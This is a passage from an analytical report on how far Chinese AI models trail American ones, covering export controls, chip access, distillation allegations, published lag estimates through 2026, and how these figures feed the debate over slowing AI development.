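| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| Chips used abroad | 1,026,000 | 3.0 months | 1.6 months |
| Both | 1,478,000 | 4.9 months | 2.7 months |
| Both, plus foreign chips bought legally | 1,938,000 | 7.7 months | 4.2 months |

If AI progress is sixfold a year, losing only smuggled chips would add between half a month and three months to China's lag. Losing every foreign-designed chip would remove about two thirds of China's computing power and roughly double the seven-month average lag that Epoch estimates.

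These numbers are probably too low for an actual laboratory. The calculation treats all chips as interchangeable, and Huawei's weaker software would make the remaining third harder to train on. It also spreads the loss evenly over the country, although some companies rent far more than others. But the change would come slowly, because a rule against new sales doesn't remove the chips already in China.

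### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with larger pretraining runs.

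The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported in November 2026 that executives at Tencent and Alibaba had told investors they expected Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said developers were worried but not yet depressed. Companies that build applications were barely affected, since few train their own models. Qian adds that chip shortages make it harder for Chinese laboratories to recruit, because researchers have less freedom to try new ideas.

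DeepSeek's remark connects the chip shortage to one particular weakness and not to the model's reasoning, which is more specific than it would need to be if the shortage were only a convenient excuse for a disappointing model. The remark also fits CAISI's and Epoch's findings that Chinese models were behind despite good scores on some popular tests.

### Training on Chinese chips

A Chinese model that came close to the frontier after training entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that China could do without American ones. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said this would be the real benchmark in future.

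DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips failed. The Straits Times reports that the company is trying again with its next flagship models, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the next generation of Qwen is training on Alibaba's own chips. Several companies already run finished models on Chinese chips, which is easier than training on them. Running models this way is weaker evidence about the lead, because developers could train a model on Nvidia chips and then move it to Huawei's.

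Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects 2027 to show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Individual Chinese chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's new Rubin chip does low-precision arithmetic about 17 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but reads memory only about five times as fast.

The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers. According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41 per cent in 2025, a figure Chan takes from the research firm IDC. If Chinese chips become good enough for training, the controls will have widened the American lead for some years and then made it harder to defend. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and the Chinese industry to be less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

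### The delays of November 2026

The most direct evidence so far is a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November instead. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

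The rule can't be the main reason that Z.ai missed its November date, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centers 90 days to get a license. The same person attributed the delay partly to American companies protecting their models better against distillation. Large models are often late for ordinary reasons, so one missed date is weak evidence for either cause.

Moonshot's delay is still a forecast. The company has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said that Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that Chinese data centers couldn't make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

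Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is just as close to the frontier when it comes out. Suppose every new Kimi model is five months behind at release. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model appears, and averages eight. If they are 12 months apart, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag if no other Chinese company releases a better model in the meantime. Releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would probably make the increase smaller.

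Both reports rest on unnamed sources. Moonshot's forecast assumes the company loses all overseas access, but BIS might grant some licenses. Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips for training.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of export controls requires estimating how good Chinese models would be without them, and other countries offer only an imperfect comparison. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, yet on Epoch's scale every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so unrestricted access to chips isn't enough by itself to reach the frontier. It might still have been enough for DeepSeek, which had built competitive models with far fewer chips than its American rivals.

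Money limits Chinese developers too. Microsoft spent about 4.5 times as much in 2025 as Alibaba plans to invest in an average year. If progress is sixfold a year, a 4.5-fold deficit in compute implies a lag of ten months, and the 16-fold deficit in compute between the two countries' top laboratories implies a lag of 19 months. On these numbers, money alone could account for about half of the predicted lag.

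But how much companies invest depends partly on what they can buy. Alibaba might spend much more if it could order as many of Nvidia's latest chips as it wanted, in which case the controls cause some of the difference in spending.

In Chan's account, the shortage also pushed Chinese developers toward mixtures of experts, more efficient ways of handling long texts, and less precise number formats. These methods hide some of the damage from the controls, because a developer that loses half its chips and doubles its efficiency will still release the same model on the same day. American developers can copy the published methods, so the controls may have sped up American progress a little.

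The effect of export controls also has no single starting date, because a chip that a company bought in 2023 still works in 2026, and a laboratory may need a year to turn new chips into a new model. The models that Chinese companies released in 2026 therefore reflect several years of rules and loopholes.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another can help isolate the effect of export controls. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. If Moonshot and Alibaba lose ground to DeepSeek and Z.ai during 2027, the remote-access rule will be a likely reason, since all four face the same American competitors and the same protections against distillation. The four also differ in money and talent, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence.

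### Why distillation matters to a lead

A lag measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, regardless of how developers built them. If a Chinese developer trained its model partly on an American model's answers, some of the model's score depends on American research, and the lag understates how far behind the developer would be on its own.

Suppose the best American model scores 160 on the ECI, and a Chinese developer could reach 150 alone but reaches 154 with distillation. At 14 points of progress a year, the published lag is about five months, but without distillation it would be between eight and nine. Both figures are correct, but the shorter lag is a better guide to what people can do with Chinese models today, while the longer one better indicates what would happen if American companies stopped releasing new models or fully protected them from distillation.

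Distillation can help a follower keep up, but overtaking the leader this way is hard because the follower trains on the output of models the leader has already finished. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve one of Alibaba's models, but cautioned in a November 2024 paper that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the paper.

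The computing power that distillation could save has grown as developers have shifted resources away from pretraining. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, the stages after pretraining, took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Distillation mainly replaces work in these later stages, so a follower that uses it can devote more of its scarce computing power to pretraining.

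### What the agencies and Anthropic allege

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

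The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions, such as V3.1. The list therefore provides little evidence about whether distillation explains the original R1, the model that started the argument over export controls.

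The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have made most of its decisions about the model, and probably finished pretraining, before Fable 5 was available.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table shows the number of Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company.

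| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |

Part of the increase may come from better detection. Tom's Hardware reported on a letter to two senators in which Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July could have added at most about 93 million. For the total to reach 151 million, Anthropic must have ended the earlier count well before July or later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

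The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a model learned, because a million answers to easy questions may teach it less than a few thousand answers to hard ones. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't express those gains in months or points. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, so its interpretation of the exchanges calls for more caution than its counts of them.

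Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, including almost 300,000 requests by Moonshot in one ten-day period. This could distort estimates of the lead, because a tester who reached a Chinese model through its developer's own service might have scored some of Claude's answers instead. Nobody has shown that this happened on a published benchmark. CAISI avoids the risk with most Chinese models by running them itself.

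### Denials and disputes over the size

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This could be true even if the agencies are right, because a developer can improve a model's design and still train it on another model's answers. In material published with its Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly, but that this wasn't deliberate.

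The Chinese government rejected the agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations" and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Khaleej Times reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The dispute is therefore more about whether Chinese developers got the data improperly, and how much it helped, than about whether they use distillation.

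Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers differ widely. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in Chinese papers. IFP's estimate of six and a half months is shaky but still the most specific public figure.

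The size of distillation's effect remains unknown. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's low scores on hacking tests were a trace of distillation, in which case they could help measure the effect. But Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain hacking ability even if few of the answers concern hacking, because general reasoning carries over. Z.ai, which Anthropic also accuses of distillation, produced a model that nearly matched Mythos in Anthropic's hacking experiments. Kimi K3 may have scored low simply because Moonshot put less effort into security.

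### Cutting off the supply

American companies have since begun to restrict this supply too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new protections cut data collection by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation explains much of China's position, Chinese models released after the change should arrive later or be further behind.

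Chan expects the two restrictions to slow different kinds of release. Distillation helps mainly with post-training, so losing it should first delay the smaller updates between major models. Losing rented chips should delay the flagships, which need large pretraining runs. Z.ai's releases don't fully match this prediction. The smaller GLM-5.4 came out in November, while the flagship GLM-5.5 was late, partly because of the protections against distillation.

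The cut may also be smaller than 90 per cent for the industry as a whole. Moonshot has begun to distill from Google's and Meta's models, according to The Business Times' source, and any company can keep using the answers it has already collected. Anthropic announced its protections 38 days before the remote-access rule took effect, so if Kimi K4 turns out late or weak, either the protections or the rule could be the cause.

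## How estimates changed after DeepSeek R1

Before DeepSeek released R1, people usually estimated the American lead in years. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) recalls that some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said on a podcast that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind the top American ones. In December 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in a television interview that the United States had once seemed a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

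These were personal judgements, and later measurements of the same period gave smaller numbers. The longest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, in May 2024, so Tsai's two years was probably too long, at least for the models themselves. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index put the gap on Arena at 9.3 per cent in January 2024. Some of the later change from "years" to "months" therefore came from people using measurements instead of guesses.

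### R1's release and reception

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with weights that anyone could download and use freely. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 math competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. It also reported that R1 scored 97.3 against o1's 96.4 on another set of math problems, and 49.2 against 48.9 on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench margin was one or two bugs out of about 500, so the two models were practically tied on these tests, though o1 did better on some others.

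DeepSeek's own figures may have overstated R1's ability on long tasks. When CAISI later ran R1 on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 25.4 per cent of the problems, about half the share DeepSeek had reported. But most models score lower in CAISI's simple agent, so this result doesn't show that o1 was far ahead.

R1 came out 34 days after o1. On Epoch AI's scale it scored 139.3, about three points below o1 and almost three points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. R1's lag was therefore about one month if measured from o1, or just over four months if measured from o1-mini. The second figure matches the shortest lag Epoch AI has found since 2023.

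American technology stocks fell sharply on 27 January. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss at $1 trillion. R1's scores had been public for a week by then, so investors were probably reacting to its cost as much as its abilities. If DeepSeek could match o1 with so few chips, American companies might not need all the chips they planned to buy.

American executives revised their estimates within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 31 January that OpenAI would still produce better models but with a smaller lead than in previous years. Amodei argued in an essay that month that DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Altman and Amodei were looking at different stages of training, and DeepSeek was further behind in pretraining than in reasoning, where everyone had only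 just started.

### Estimates from 2025 to December 2026

The table lists public estimates by the date of the data or, for lags, the date of publication. Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure is from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and its latest figure is from The Business Times.

| Date | Publisher | Method | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI | Arena ratings | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% |
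| December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | Best available each day | 7 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena ratings | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 2.7% |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | Own tests in five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | Not named | 6% |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | Own tests in four domains | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
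| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Estimated ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28% |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Forecast from press reports | Not named | Up to 9 months |
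| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Benchmark scores | Not named | 6.5 months |

The percentage gap shrank over 2026 only on LiveBench, from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 in May, 6 in June and 3 by October. The Arena gap grew slightly between February 2025 and March 2026. The 28 per cent American lead in November was measured on a third scale, so it can't be compared with the 3 per cent in October.

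The estimated lags changed much less. Every lag in the table based on government tests or a capability index like Epoch AI's is between four and eight months. Estimates for open-weight models are similar. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months in December 2025, based on other organizations' data, although Epoch AI had found an average of three months in October.

Tom's Hardware's nine-month figure is a forecast of how far Chinese developers could fall behind if the new chip rules and the protections against distillation hold them back. It also starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, so it isn't evidence that the lag had already grown by three months or more.

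Scores on the same tests are better evidence that the gap widened in November. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race* reported 58 points for the leading Claude model and 46 for Moonshot's newest Kimi model after Artificial Analysis introduced its October tests. By late November the best scores were 65 and 47. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 because Anthropic released a better model.

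### Why the figures moved

Chinese developers caught up when reasoning models appeared. They had needed 14 months to pass GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The method was new, so American companies had only a short head start. DeepSeek could also still turn V3 into R1 with very little spending on reinforcement learning.

China's lag grew again in the second half of 2025. On Epoch AI's December 2025 scores, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking reached 145.3 in July. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released three more strong models over the next four months, but these scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so the best Chinese score hardly changed. The best American score meanwhile rose from about 147 to 154, and the gap grew from two points to almost nine. CAISI noted in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking that more and more Chinese companies were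 reaching the Chinese frontier.

A second catch-up followed in 2026. The best evidence, though it covers only hacking, comes from 70 tasks that AISI chose for comparing models over time. On these tasks, the best open-weight models were four or five months behind, compared with six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests.

Release dates also moved the estimates. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reported that nearly every leading Chinese laboratory except DeepSeek released a flagship model in the weeks before the Chinese New Year on 17 February 2026. It put the Chinese laboratories within three months of the top American models, comparing Z.ai's GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was then just under three months old. An estimate from that week shows the gap at its smallest. Three weeks earlier, the day before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, Epoch's estimate of China's lag was above nine months.

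Analysts also disagreed about which model counted as the best available. In June 2026, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points behind Claude Opus 4.8. The gap would have been nine points if the comparison had included Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had by then switched off.

Banyan Hill wrote that the best open-weight models scored only 32 on the October tests, 14 points below Moonshot's newest model. Tom's Hardware, however, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. If Banyan Hill is right, the best American model led the best open-weight model by 26 points, while the United States led China by 12.

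Stanford HAI's 2025 report put the Arena gap in February 2025 at 1.7 per cent, but its 2026 report gives 0.4 per cent for the same month. The later edition used ratings adjusted for style, which may explain the difference. With the revised figure, the gap appears to have widened from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent over the following year, a much larger increase than the original figure would have shown.

### The summer of 2026

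Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 July Chow wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and one week after GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't match either of them on the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap in release dates was shorter than the lag in capability.

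The next day, UK AISI / CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models. Bloomberg Intelligence reported the same day that the gap on LiveBench had fallen to a record low of 6 per cent, a June figure that did not include Kimi K3. That week's news could have supported a story that China had almost caught up or one that it was far behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place by 15 September as new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI overtook it, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On 17 July it had scored 57, three points behind the best American model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, so the gap had probably grown to nine points before Artificial Analysis changed its tests on 4 September. On the new tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and Kimi K3 scored 44, so the gap was still nine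 points.

New American models therefore explain most of the fall, although Kimi K3 is also slightly further behind some of its rivals on the new tests. A rank can also exaggerate a change, because several new models will push a model down several places even if each is only one point better.

The lag changed more slowly. scaling01's mid-July estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months would have grown to between 6.4 and 7.3 months by mid-September if no better Chinese model had appeared. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which may have shortened the lag a little. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the model as strong, with genuine benchmark scores, but probably narrower than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol.

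American companies had also been holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 came out. scaling01 guessed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had probably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were delaying their release because of legal uncertainty. Fable 5.1 came out within about six weeks, which supports this guess. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese companies had very good unreleased models too (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Nobody outside the companies can check either side's unreleased models.

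Three weeks after Kimi K3 fell to ninth place, Bloomberg Intelligence announced the 3 per cent gap on LiveBench. That figure is for a different Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on a different test. The American lead could therefore shrink on one leaderboard while it grew on another.

### Estimates from people with a stake

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. Hours later he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China, and a very close race supports Huang's argument that export controls only push Chinese developers toward other suppliers. Huang gave no measurement for either claim, and Epoch estimated at the time that China was more than six months behind.

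Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. The first claim fits the measurements. The second is harder to test, and it suits a company that sells competing models and is proud of inventing new methods.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios. A month later Sacks, who already opposed excessive regulation of AI, cited Kimi K3 as evidence that the United States should not slow down AI with it, NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the chip controls and runs CAISI, cited the tests of Kimi K3 as evidence that America was still ahead.

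Chinese executives have sometimes been more cautious than American ones. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that the gap between the United States and China might be widening. Z.ai had gone public two days earlier, and the warning had no obvious appeal to its new shareholders, though such a warning could help a company ask for more computing power.

Z.ai was less modest when promoting GLM-5.2, placing the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai's market value had by then grown from $7 billion to about $65 billion, so its shareholders had a lot to gain from a flattering comparison. Clark notes that Moonshot, by contrast, wrote in its announcement of Kimi K3 that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6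 Sol.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of its general ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the suspicion is reasonable. Interconnects adds that many companies buy training data for benchmarks they are behind on, which would inflate American scores too.

Newspapers can have a stake too. Alibaba, which released a new model the same week as Kimi K3, owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article about a lead of weeks. The article discloses this ownership. The state-owned China Daily highlighted Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Both newspapers were repeating views or figures that American analysts had also published.

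### Forecasts of parity

State of AI, an annual industry report, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis, before the report's October 2026 edition. The prediction required a lead in general ability that lasted through routine updates. Kimi K3 seems to have come closest of any Chinese model on Artificial Analysis, where it ranked third in July. It also ranked first on Arena's web-design leaderboard, but the prediction excluded such narrow wins.

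An earlier State of AI forecast was more accurate. It predicted in 2024 that an open alternative to o1 would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and R1 did so within months, by tiny margins.

In July 2026 Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap between open and closed models was collapsing exponentially and would soon disappear. His forecast extended the decline AISI had found, from ten months to four. CAISI's estimate two months later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, and Barry, using Epoch's cybersecurity index, found a lag of six to seven months. The lag had not continued to fall, but "soon" is too vague to call the forecast wrong.

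scaling01 gave dates that are easier to check. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's trend would overtake Anthropic's in February 2027. By late November 2026 Moonshot's best model was 18 points behind Anthropic's, so this now looks very unlikely.

The same author predicted that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI by 23 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from early November to late February. This prediction may well come true. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three points behind Fable 5.1, which is newer than Mythos Preview, on the Artificial Analysis index. But Moonshot's models have tended to do better on that index than on the ECI.

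### The lead in the debate on slowing AI

Estimates of the lead became part of the argument over whether American companies should slow down. The Korea Times reported that on 13 September President Trump summed up the case for speed as "Whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei calls for a slowdown but accepts part of this argument. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, so that American companies have time for safety work.

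A simple calculation shows how much the size of the lead matters to this argument. Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese developers keep their present pace and American developers slow to a fraction s of theirs. If both countries had been progressing equally fast, Chinese models would catch up after

L / (1 − s) months

If American progress halved, a four-month lead would last eight months, an eight-month lead would last 16, and the 1.5-month lead that scaling01 calculated from the Artificial Analysis index would last three. The formula can't use Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 per cent, because it isn't a length of time.

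The formula probably underestimates how long the lead would last, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from during a slowdown. It also leaves out American companies' unreleased models.

Qian replies that the size of the lead doesn't drive the debate. China has been behind on Epoch's index all along, yet people in Washington keep saying that it is catching up or about to win. Qian thinks many of them are still reacting to the shock of R1. They look for a hidden Chinese advantage in talent, electricity or data, or worry that China is better at selling and spreading AI even if its models are weaker.

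Qian argues that many of these fears rest on selective evidence. Several famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese and platforms like WeChat block outside crawlers.

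If Qian is right, a longer lead won't make people in Washington more willing to slow down, and "get ahead first" will remain an argument against any limit on the speed of development. The history of the estimates gives this some support, since measured lags in 2026 were mostly between four and eight months while the public mood changed from alarm in July to confidence in November.

Fear doesn't explain all of the disagreement. People who trusted the index that put Kimi K3 six weeks behind had good reason to think a slowdown was risky, and more reason than those who trusted CAISI's estimate of eight months. Qian's evidence is also about how far behind China is now, while Amodei's argument depends on how quickly Chinese developers would advance if American companies slowed down, which nobody has been able to observe.
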